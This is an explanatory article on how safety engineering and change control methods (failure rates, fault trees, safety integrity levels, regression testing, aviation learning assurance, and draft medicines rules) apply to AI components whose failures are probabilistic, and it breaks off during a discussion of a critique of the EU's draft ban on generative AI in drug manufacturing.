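# Safety engineering and change control when AI components fail probabilistically

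## What safety engineering and change control assume about failure

Safety engineering tries to prevent technical systems from harming people, property or the environment. Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to propose, analyse, test and approve changes to a previously approved system that is already in service, and to keep a way of undoing them. Both practices developed around hardware that wears out at known rates, software that follows a written specification, and people, whose mistakes engineers roughly understand.

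Designers now put AI components into the same systems. An AI component is a part whose behaviour comes from training data rather than a programmer's instructions, such as the image classifier in a car or a language-model agent that edits code. These components err on inputs that nobody listed beforehand, and their error rate depends on the user, the task and the version. Engineers disagree about how much of the older toolkit still applies to them, and following that disagreement requires knowing what the tools are and what assumptions they rest on.

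### Hazards, random failures and systematic failures

Safety engineering starts from hazards, which are system states in which an accident can happen but need not. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along the pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. This is a hazard even though usually nobody steps out in front of the robot. Several faults could put the robot in that state, including a wrong prediction by the pedestrian detector, a bug in the speed controller and a brake malfunction.

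IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, classifies failures by cause. A random failure results from physical degradation of hardware, such as corroded relay contacts, and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the specification or a process. It recurs under the same conditions, and only a change to the design or process eliminates it. For example, if a relay fails because its designer chose contacts too small for the current, an identical replacement will have the same fault.

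For random failures engineers mostly use a constant-rate model. Suppose that a working part has the same small chance λ of failing in every hour, however old it is. The surviving share R of a large batch then shrinks in proportion to itself, dR/dt = −λR, and the solution is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

where R(t), the reliability, is the chance that a part still works after t hours. The chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt stays below 0.1. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, print some of the data that NASA used for the Space Shuttle. One row concerns a burst disk, a membrane that ruptures to relieve pressure. It leaks at a rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a mission exposes it for 217.5 hours, and so the chance of a leak on one mission is 0.0055, or about 1 in 180. The same row gives a median rate of 6.58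 × 10⁻⁶ with an error factor of 15, meaning that the analysts allowed for a true rate fifteen times higher or lower than the median. Numbers in this field have never been very precise, even for metal parts.

Real parts do not have constant failure rates. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, describes the usual "bathtub" curve, in which the failure rate starts high as badly made parts fail, stays flat for a long time, then rises as parts wear out. Engineers keep their parts on the flat stretch by running new ones before delivery so that the weak ones fail in the factory (burn-in), and by replacing old ones before wear begins. Schäbe also warns that a failure rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. A heavier load on a mechanical part changes the probability law. High voltage from a railway line can destroy an unprotected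 circuit at once, whatever failure rate was measured in the laboratory.

### Failure mode and effects analysis, and fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the parts. The analyst lists each part, the ways in which it can fail, and what each failure does to the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000:

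| Failure mode of one amplifier | Share of its failures | Probability | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90% | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | None, since the other amplifier carries on |
| Short | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | System fails |
| 28 other modes together | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Not analysed, so counted as system failure |

The two critical rows add up to 1 × 10⁻⁴ for each amplifier and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the pair, a tenth of the figure the analyst would get by assuming that any failure of either amplifier brings the system down. The treatment of the 28 miscellaneous modes is typical of safety engineering. Nobody worked out their effects, so the analyst assumes that any of them would bring the system down. This adds only a small probability of system failure, because in experience with this type of amplifier those modes account for only a twentieth of failures.

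An FMEA considers failures one at a time, so it misses the case in which both amplifiers fail open. Fault trees deal with combinations. The analyst starts from an unwanted "top event", identifies what could cause it, and joins the causes with gates. An AND gate needs all of its inputs to occur, and an OR gate needs only one. The branches end in basic events with available probabilities.

In a fault tree for a fuel line with two shut-off valves in series, the top event might be "fuel keeps flowing after the shutdown command". Both valves have to stick open for this to happen, so the gate is an AND. If each valve sticks open once in 100 demands, independently of the other, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If the top event is instead "no fuel when the engine needs it", either valve can cause it by sticking shut, so the gate is an OR. If sticking shut is just as common,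 the probability is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001, or roughly 2 in 100. Adding the second valve therefore makes a failure to stop fuel 100 times less likely, but makes a failure to supply it about twice as likely.

Analysts break larger trees into minimal cut sets, each of which is a smallest combination of basic events sufficient to cause the top event. They multiply the probabilities within each cut set and add the results, an approximation that works well when the probabilities are small. Suppose one controller commands both valves to close and fails once in 1,000 demands. The tree now has two minimal cut sets, the failure of both valves (0.0001) and the failure of the controller (0.001), for a total of 0.0011. The controller accounts for ten elevenths of that risk, so a third valve would barely reduce it. Human error is also included as a probability per act, although Stamatelatos and colleagues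 note that analysts often have to rely on expert opinion because the recorded error rates do not fit the case.

All this depends on the components failing separately. In the handbook, a cut set of identical valves is a warning sign, because one manufacturing defect could disable them all. It also depends on the analyst's imagination, because a fault tree contains only the faults the analyst judged realistic.

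Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and it was unacceptably low. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986, and in the meantime the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sets reliability targets for safety functions. A safety function is a protective action of the whole system, such as shutting off the fuel when the pressure gets too high. Its target is one of four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). Functions that the plant calls on once a year or less have a limit on the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when something calls on it. Functions in frequent or continuous use have a limit on dangerous failures per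 hour. The essay *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the bands from the standard's 2010 edition:

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous use: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
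| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. The lower limit of SIL 4 is a cap on claims. Under the standard, nobody may claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours, though a system that fails less often still qualifies.

On the arithmetic alone, one of the shut-off valves above reaches SIL 1 (0.01) and the pair reaches SIL 3 (0.0001). The second valve adds two levels provided the two fail independently, which is why so much of the argument in this field is about independence. For continuous use, SIL 4 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Nobody observes such a rate directly, so for hardware, engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts.

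### Why software gets a process instead of a rate

Software has no parts that wear out, so its failures come from defects. *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces the idea of the safety integrity level (SIL) to guidelines from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The executive's experts thought that systematic failures, especially software defects, did not lend themselves to probabilities, so they used a "level of safety integrity" instead of a number. IEC 61508 nevertheless attached failure rates to the levels, along with lists of recommended development techniques such as module testing, programming standards, static analysis (examining code without running it) and formal proof. A SIL is therefore both a failure target for a safety function and a label for a way of writing software.

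The two meanings are only loosely connected. *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, a support page by the equipment maker Omron, gives the IEC's explanation that a numerical demonstration that a system has met its SIL is in general possible only for random hardware failures, and that assessors have to judge software qualitatively. A team that writes software for a SIL 3 function therefore shows that it followed the techniques for SIL 3, rather than measuring a failure rate. The standard calls the quality this gives a component "systematic capability". Ladkin (2020) writes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that this quality is non-numerical and that the standard deliberately leaves out the probabilities of systematic failure, though the question remains controversial.

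Bishop finds no technical basis for the link between the techniques and the rates, and he has data from a real project that followed a SIL 1 process to write a 200,000-line program. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend suggested that one or two dangerous faults remained when final operational testing began. Bishop then applies a worst-case bound. If a program has N faults at the start of a test lasting T hours, the failure rate at the end is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. This assumes that the pattern of use stays the same during the test and that developers fix each fault the first time it appears. With one or two dangerous faults at the start and 1,060 hours of final testing, the bound allows a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while SIL 1 requires more than 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The equipment went on to run for 3,000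 hours without a dangerous failure, so the bound was cautious, but 3,000 hours is also far short of 100,000. The system as a whole met its safety requirements because other safeguards outside the software absorbed the software's failures. One project proves little about the average, but this one makes it hard to believe that following the recommended process is enough to achieve the required rate.

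*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects the argument, made by some engineers, that statistics is no use for software because all software failures are systematic. A program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time. But the inputs it receives depend partly on chance, so its failures do too, and their frequency can be studied like any other. That frequency depends on both the program and its operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in use. This seems right in principle, but it leaves open how many tests it would take to support a SIL this way.

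### Change control on one ordinary change

Part 3 of the standard (IEC, 2010) covers configuration management and the safe modification of software, and the draft third edition (IEC, 2025) also has a clause on software modification. Industries name the steps differently, but the procedure looks much the same. The following example uses invented figures.

A controller at a chemical plant closes the inlet valve of a storage tank when the level sensor reads 90% full. The liquid sloshes during filling, so the reading fluctuates and the valve sometimes closes too early. An engineer wants the program to average the reading over five seconds instead of one.

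Before anyone changes the code, there has to be a baseline, which is an exact record of the approved system. Here, the baseline is version 4.2 of the program with its settings, documents and test results. Without it, nobody could tell afterwards what had changed. The engineer then files a change request that states what she wants to change and why.

Most of the thinking goes into the impact analysis, which establishes what the change can affect and therefore what she must test again. She searches the program for everything that uses the averaged level and finds the shut-off, the high-level alarm and the operator's display. Then she works out the delay. When the level rises steadily, the new five-second average lags behind it by about 2.5 seconds, compared with half a second before, so the valve gets its command two seconds later. At a filling rate of 20 litres a second, that puts another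 40 litres into the tank. The space above the 90% mark holds 2,000 litres, and 200 litres already flow in during the ten seconds the valve takes to close, so on paper the change is safe by a margin she can calculate.

She now runs regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what worked before still works. She repeats the tests for the shut-off, the alarm and the display, and writes a new one for sloshing. She leaves out the tests for pump scheduling because the impact analysis showed that it never uses the averaged level. The plant's safety engineer, who did not work on the change, reads the request, the analysis and the results, and approves the change. The plant installs version 4.3 at the next shutdown and keeps version 4.2 for a rollback. Staff have rehearsed the rollback procedure, and the plan states when to use it, such as when a valve command comes more than three seconds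 late.

Strictly speaking, the plant now has a different program. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats changed software as a new item rather than a repaired one, so version 4.2's years of trouble-free operation are evidence only about version 4.2. In practice, engineers rely on the impact analysis to justify applying most of that evidence to the new version.

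The safety engineer's approval is a review gate, a point that work may not pass until a named person or body has approved it. Unlike a test, a gate blocks the change by default, so the old version keeps running if the safety engineer is on holiday or unconvinced. The gate also makes somebody answerable for the decision and brings in someone with different knowledge. The safety engineer might ask whether the tank ever fills from two lines at once, which would double the flow and which no existing test covers. A gate's contribution to safety is limited by the problems the reviewer can notice, and experiments are needed to measure how many reviewers do notice.

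### Five assumptions, and what AI components do to them

These tools assume that behaviour is specified, failure rates are stable, failures have separate causes, small changes have bounded effects, and reviewers can see errors by inspection. None of these assumptions is strictly true of conventional systems. Identical valves share defects, and the software in Bishop's example had no known failure rate. But the assumptions hold closely and often enough that engineers can handle the exceptions.

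Like other software, an AI component does not wear out, so IEC 61508 would class its failures as systematic and prescribe a rigorous process. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains that the established methods suit the platforms that train and run a model, where they catch errors such as division by zero. They are poorly suited to finding the limits of what the model has learned.

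The first problem is specification. An FMEA needs a list of ways to fail, and a fault tree needs a clear line between failure and success. Burton observes that in machine learning, training data replaces a detailed specification, because nobody can write down the correct output for every possible input except in the most trivial applications. Engineers set constraints instead, but these also need detail. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is incomplete until someone has decided what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the car must detect one, how much of the pedestrian can be hidden, and how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate.

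Within any chosen constraints, the model still errs on sets of inputs that nobody has identified. The classifier in *Safety* recognises a stop sign but fails when the sign is slightly rotated, the light is poor or there is fog. With small stickers in the right places, it mistakes the stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The amplifier had 28 obscure failure modes, which together accounted for 5% of its failures. Nobody knows how many such modes the classifier has or what share of its failures they account for.

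Using λ assumes that the failure rate is stable. Burton's corresponding condition for a model is a ratio based on P(i), the probability that input i occurs in use. Burton divides the total probability of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions about operating conditions and for which the model keeps its guarantees by the total probability of all inputs that satisfy those assumptions. The component is acceptable if the result is at least some agreed value. The probabilities P(i) are the operational profile, and Burton points out that nobody can know them fully for something as complex as road traffic. They also change after release, which is drift in use.

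Suppose, for illustration, that a model errs on 0.1% of images taken in clear weather and on 5% of those taken in fog. If fog makes up 1% of use, the model errs on about 0.15% of all images. On a coast where fog makes up 20% of use, the same model errs on about 1.1%, roughly seven times as often, although nobody has altered it. Schäbe gives the same warning about loads on mechanical parts. But an engineer knows to ask about load, whereas for a learned model the relevant condition may be one that nobody has thought to record.

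Two models from different companies may not fail from separate causes, because both may have learned from much the same web pages or the same public collection of images. If the shared training data has a gap, both models may have it too. Multiplying their failure probabilities, 0.01 by 0.01, then underestimates how often both fail together, and only testing them jointly can show by how much.

The engineer at the chemical plant could leave out the pump-scheduling tests because she could trace the averaged level through the program. Retraining a neural network typically changes a great many of its numerical weights at once, and no index links each weight to the behaviour it supports, so her impact analysis could not rule out any tests. Regression tests are also less reliable when a component's outputs are sampled. Language models commonly choose each next piece of text by a weighted random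 draw, so the same question can get different answers. If a model answers a question wrongly in one run out of twenty, it will still pass a single test of that question 95% of the time and ten in a row about 60% of the time.

Review by inspection relies on errors being recognizable. A broken level sensor often reads zero or an impossible level. A language model's mistakes have the same grammar and assured tone as its correct answers, so a reviewer can't spot them from the wording alone. A confidence score would help if it matched how often the model is right. In Burton's view, engineers have to require and verify this match. For example, about 80% of the objects a model detects with a score of 0.8 should really be there.

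### Varying output is different from unpredictable failure

The word "non-deterministic", often used to explain the difficulty with AI components, conflates two properties that need different remedies. The first is varying output, which means the same input can produce different results on different occasions. The second is unpredictable failure, which means nobody can tell beforehand on which inputs, or in which uses, the component will go wrong.

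A component's outputs can vary even when its errors are predictable. For example, one standard way to estimate the area of an irregular shape is to scatter random points over a square containing it and count how many land inside the shape. The answer changes from run to run. But if the shape fills about half of the square and there are 10,000 points, the standard error is half a percentage point of the square's area, which an engineer can calculate in advance. The engineer could therefore use such a routine in a safety function and state exactly how far to trust it.

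The stop-sign classifier is the opposite case. With its weights frozen and no random draws, it gives the same photograph the same label every time. Its failure on the sign with the stickers is systematic in the full IEC 61508 sense, since it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. But engineers have no list of the photographs that cause such failures, and can at best estimate how often they occur over many uses. A failure is probabilistic if it has a frequency over many uses but can't be predicted in a single use, so even a perfectly repeatable model can have many probabilistic failures.

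The difference matters in practice because developers can often turn sampling off. This lets engineers reproduce a failure to study it and makes regression tests repeatable, but it leaves the unmapped regions unchanged. Running the same thousand questions again on a sampled model gives new information about how often it gets each one wrong, whereas a second run on a repeatable model adds nothing, and only fresh inputs drawn from the operational profile provide more information about the failure rate.

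## The view that existing methods can be extended to AI

Standards committees and aviation regulators mostly treat learned behaviour as a new source of systematic failure that they can control with new requirements on the development process. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) explains that engineers concentrated on random failures while safety functions consisted only of hardware, then turned to systematic failures as software took over more of those functions. For machine learning, the committee keeps the existing concepts of risk reduction and adds measures against systematic failure.

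Much of what goes wrong in machine learning fits this description. Someone labels a lorry as a bridge, or nobody collects pictures taken in snow, or copies of the test images end up in the training set and make the results look better than they are. Each of these mistakes has a definite cause that a careful team can look for and remove. It is harder to know how much error remains, because a model can still err when everybody has done their job properly.

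### The gap in the car standard

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, and its sixth part covers software development. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how machine learning affects the standard. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) then went through its software requirements one by one.

They found that the standard assumes a written specification, which a learned component lacks. Many of the recommended techniques also assume that a programmer writes the software as a sequence of instructions. One of them is a rule that each subprogram should have a single entry and a single exit. The code that runs a neural network can follow this rule, since it consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition, but following it does not show whether the network recognises cyclists. The standard also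 expects engineers to divide a system into parts and give each part its own safety requirements, which is hardly possible if one network turns camera images directly into steering commands.

Salay and Czarnecki kept the standard's requirements that still made sense and proposed new ones for the gaps. The committees have since worked in much the same way.

### Sorting AI by technology and by use

TR 5469 is written for all industries that use IEC 61508. According to ISO/IEC, the mature safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The committee therefore offers a grid that helps engineers decide how far the existing standards carry them. One side of the grid is the usage level, which depends on what the AI component does. The chemical plant from the previous section, where a controller shuts a valve when a tank is nearly full, can illustrate each level:

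| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A network judges the liquid level from a camera image and closes the valve |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | The network warns the operator when the level sensor disagrees with the camera |
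| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety function (B1 if the finished function can decide automatically, B2 if not) | A language model drafts code for the controller |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network sets the filling rate, and its errors make the shut-off act more often |
| D | Works outside the safety function, separated well enough to have no effect on it | A network on another computer forecasts deliveries |

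AI components also fall into three technology classes. A component belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under the existing standards, and to Class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify further methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It belongs to Class III if they can't identify such methods.

Suppose the plant estimates the level from a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, using a formula fitted to past readings. If the tank holds water, each metre of depth adds about 9.8 kilopascals, so an engineer can compare the fitted slope with the physics. This is close to what ISO/IEC consider the easiest case, where a known scientific relationship makes the model transparent and sufficiently complete, so Class I seems right. For the camera network, no formula relates pixel brightness to liquid depth. If the engineers can specify enough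 additional checks, such as tests with a dirty lens, with foam on the surface and under every kind of lighting the plant has, the network is in Class II. Since it closes the valve itself, it falls under A1, Class II in the grid, and the engineers have to put together a suitable set of requirements for it. If they can't specify enough checks, the network is in Class III, and they can't use the grid to justify letting it close the valve itself. They could still use it at level D, or at level C with a conventional shut-off to catch its errors.

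The scheme's weakness is that the boundary between Class II and Class III depends on whether adequate methods exist, which people dispute. Two competent engineers could therefore put the camera network in different classes. The grid usefully requires them to state their reasons, but it provides no evidence that the additional checks work.

For AI that cannot be shown to comply directly with the existing standards, ISO/IEC divide the work into three stages, roughly data collection, learning and the production of outputs. Engineers choose the properties they need at each stage and derive acceptance criteria from them. The committee also reuses some older methods, including a failure mode and effects analysis of the training process, in which the analyst lists the steps of training instead of the parts of a machine. For the step "label the images", a failure mode might be that the labeller reads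 the level from a reflection, and the effect would be that the network closes the valve too late.

ISO/IEC acknowledge that learning from data has limits. If the training data omit important cases, the model will be wrong in those cases. Adding many more examples of common situations can make the model worse, because it then fits rare but real situations less well. A model that keeps learning in service also drifts away from the behaviour that engineers tested, which weakens the evidence for its safety.

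### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for road vehicles

Two older car industry standards are relevant here. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, in which something fails to work as designed, such as a camera whose cable breaks. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, in which everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, a working camera may film an overturned lorry but feed the images to a network that was never trained on images of one.

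*Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle. Developers use its causal model of how insufficiencies arise to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. For example, ISO 21448 does not apply to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, because the unit needs no awareness of surrounding traffic.

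The committee in effect asks developers to treat a dataset as an engineered part, with its own life cycle running from safety analysis through requirements, design and collection to verification, validation and maintenance. This is a sensible answer to Salay and Czarnecki's point about missing specifications, because a reviewer can check a data requirement, for example a hypothetical one for "at least 2,000 images of children partly hidden by parked cars". The specification also covers data collection from vehicles on the road, as well as the retraining and re-approval of models, which ra 

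ise their own problems about evidence gathered before the change.

ISO/PAS 8800 asks each project to construct its own assurance argument. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and is changing too quickly, for anyone to give detailed requirements on process or product that would achieve an acceptably low residual risk. This approach is considerably less prescriptive than that of IEC 61508, which lists recommended techniques.

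### Learning assurance, step by step

Aviation has gone furthest in turning the idea into a sequence of steps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance" and summarised the evidence it expects in a paper for the Asia-Pacific conference of civil aviation authorities, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) (EASA, 2026). Developers must show that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The agency holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

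Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean (2021) added another V in the middle for data and training, making a W. One of the worked cases in EASA's 2024 concept paper is a visual landing guidance system, developed from the work with Daedalean. The details below are invented, but they follow the steps for a camera system that finds the runway.

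The team starts with the **operational domain**, the set of conditions in which the system may be used. It might cover paved runways in daylight, at distances from 4 kilometres down to 300 metres, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres. Snow-covered runways are outside this domain, so either the aircraft has to detect them or the crew must not use the system there. The developers also need to define the domain by what affects the model's input, such as the height of the sun, the camera's angle and the amount of dirt on the lens. If the domain doesn't realistically describe how the system will be used, the rest of the evidence is worth little.

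The team next sets the **data requirements**. Four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and five bands of distance make 60 combinations, and the team sets a minimum number of images for each. It also specifies how accurate the labels must be (for example, the marked corners of the runway must lie within two pixels of the true ones) and where every image came from. The team should divide the data by runway, so that the final test uses only runways that are absent from the training images. If the same runway appears in both sets, the model can do well by memorizing the surrounding fields.

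The team then **trains** the model, recording the network's structure, the training settings, the software and data versions, and the starting random numbers so that somebody else can repeat the process. Usually it trains many candidates and compares them on a second set of images reserved for this purpose. It must not use the final test images to choose, because the top score among a hundred candidates on any one test is partly due to luck.

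**Verification of the trained model** uses those untouched test images. Suppose the model misplaces the runway in 100 of 10,000 images, an error rate of 1%, which meets the requirement. If 60 of those errors come from the 500 images with a low sun, the error rate for that condition is 12%, a serious weakness that is not visible in the average. The team therefore checks each condition separately. It also adds glare, noise and blur to see how quickly performance gets worse. Finally, it repeats the tests on the aircraft's computer, because that computer may store the weights with less precision than the training computer, and the rounding can change some outputs.

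The last step is **evidence that the model generalises**, meaning that it will do about as well on new inputs from the domain as it did in the test. Let r be the measured error rate on n test images and R the true error rate in use. If the images are independent and drawn from the operational profile, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test was misleadingly good:

P(R > r + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

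Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln 20 / 2n). For 10,000 images, ε is 0.012, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 2.2%. For the 500 low-sun images, ε is 0.055, and the corresponding limit is about 17.5%. Sharper formulas exist for low error rates, but they depend on the same two conditions. Successive pictures from one landing look almost alike, so 10,000 frames from 50 landings provide much less information than 10,000 independent images would. The bound also does not hold if the team has misjudged the operational profile.

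Another kind of bound uses the training data and a measure of how many different functions the network could have learned. For large networks, this bound often allows an error rate above 100%, so it is true but useless. EASA knew that developers did not yet have agreed ways of producing the evidence it was asking for. In its 2024 concept paper, it said that research would complete the means of compliance. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the project it had in mind, a two-year study by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The study covered generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness.

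How much of this a developer has to do depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. EASA distinguishes AI that only gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions (Level 0), AI that assists a person (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). Under its approach, a software tool used on the ground may not need qualification if someone verifies its output fully and independently, but it does if people rely on the output without such a check. The agency adds that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and it expects operators to keep watching for data drift and declining performance after approval.

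### How far the rules have got

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet replied to them in September. EASA had also yet to publish a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

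EASA's guidance is further along than its rules. In June 2026, the agency released a new draft of the concept paper, adding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Consultation on the draft ended on 12 August.

Manufacturers will also need an industry standard for how to comply. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on one, called ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. The committee first reviewed the existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). In its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee describes the gap it found as a loss of traceability between the function's requirements and the details of the design.

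The draft standard is deliberately narrow. It applies only to models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers still have to carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the result calls for more than development assurance level C. C is the middle of aviation's five levels, which run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. The ban on learning in service is in line with the advice of Britain's military aviation regulator, which recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed within a defined operational domain (MAA, 2025).

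The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 but warned that the schedule might change. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists three supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027.

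On the industrial side, ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to extend TR 5469. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, which a technical report cannot. Its third part, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record. A committee draft is an early version, so an engineer who has to justify a Class II component today still works mainly from information and advice.

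### The objection that a process is not a failure rate

Ladkin objected in 2024, writing about what he calls "oracular" subsystems, that a developer could follow a process exactly and still not know how often the resulting model errs. The term suits a component that returns an answer without a derivation an engineer could check.

Bishop made the same complaint about ordinary software much earlier. But a good process for ordinary software at least produces direct evidence of how the software behaves. A reviewer can check a function against its specification, and some functions can be proved correct for every possible input. A trained model has no complete specification, and nobody can read its weights as they would read code. The process records show that the team was careful, and careful teams probably do produce better models, but nobody can infer from them whether the error rate is 1 in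 100 or 1 in 100,000.

The ED-324/ARP6983 committee has not answered Ladkin directly, though its slides contain the outline of a reply. SAE International and EUROCAE call their approach performance-based because they equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. Under this approach the process includes a measurement, and a model that misses its threshold fails however well the team documented it. The committee also relies on the surrounding system to limit the consequences of errors, and on the cap at level C to keep the method away from functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

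If the runway camera takes ten pictures a second, it takes 36,000 an hour, and an error rate of 1% means 360 wrong answers an hour. For large aircraft, regulators usually want a level C failure to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. The surrounding system therefore has to make isolated errors harmless, for example by ignoring any runway position that disagrees with the previous five. This works well if the errors are scattered, but badly if they come from glare that lasts for ten seconds, because the previous five positions may be wrong as well. The error rate per image doesn't show whether errors are scattered or clustered, so the team would have to measure how they cluster during whole landings.

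In the same slides, SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", which is harder to accept. This wording suits a program with a specification, but a model that passes with a 1% error rate is correct only in the sense that it met its threshold, and it will still get about one image in a hundred wrong.

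Anyone who gives this reply therefore concedes much of Ladkin's point, since a threshold test is a measurement. The process mostly makes that measurement credible. Without rules about separate runways, untouched test images and coverage of the operational domain, the 1% figure would mean very little. Critics of process-based standards tend to undervalue this contribution, but it does not reduce the number of test images the team needs for a given claim. To justify giving the process more credit, the committees would need the kind of data that Bishop had for software, in this case the error rates in service of a set of models developed under the process.

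In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, the US National Academies (2025) took a position between these two. They saw real opportunities for machine learning in safety-critical systems, but concluded that using it safely requires new research and much closer work between machine learning specialists, who have mostly aimed at good average performance, and safety engineers, who worry about rare and harmful failures. They produced a research agenda rather than a procedure manufacturers could apply now. If the Academies are right, the committees are writing some of their requirements before anyone has the methods to meet them.

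## The view that unpredictable components must be excluded or enclosed

If nobody yet knows how to assure a learned component, a regulator can keep it out of every function whose failure could hurt someone. European medicines inspectors have proposed a ban of this kind. Control engineers have a milder approach, which lets the component operate within limits that a simpler part enforces.

### The draft ban in drug manufacturing

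Factories that make medicines for the European Union follow its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which has annexes on subjects such as sterile products and computer systems. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a new annex about AI. According to the Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working under the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators from outside Europe.

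PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static, meaning their parameters don't change during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. It therefore concludes that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers may use them in non-critical applications if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose.

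A model that looks for cracks in filled vials could qualify. The manufacturer would have to test it on every relevant type of defect and show that it does at least as well as the inspection it replaces. Staff who had seen the test images could not train the model unless they worked alongside a colleague who had not. The system would record which parts of an image led to each rejection, and the manufacturer would consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence was very low. After release, even a new kind of glass would count as a change, and the manufacturer would have to retest the model or justify not doing so.

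The drafters gave no reasons for the exclusion, and the entry next to "Reasons for changes" is only "Not applicable (new annex)". ISO/IEC's warning about drift from tested behaviour would justify the rule against learning in service. That rule also predates the current language models. *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications* (Alstrup, 2021) limited its inspection questions to static algorithms. Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector, later became rapporteur of the group that drafted the annex.

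The most useful account of the determinism rule comes from a critic. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes validation as a claim about continuity. Last year's test results are evidence about next year because the system is still much the same, and change control shows when it no longer is. Random output alone need not break that claim, in his view, since drug makers already validate biological assays that vary. He is more worried about four other properties of language models:

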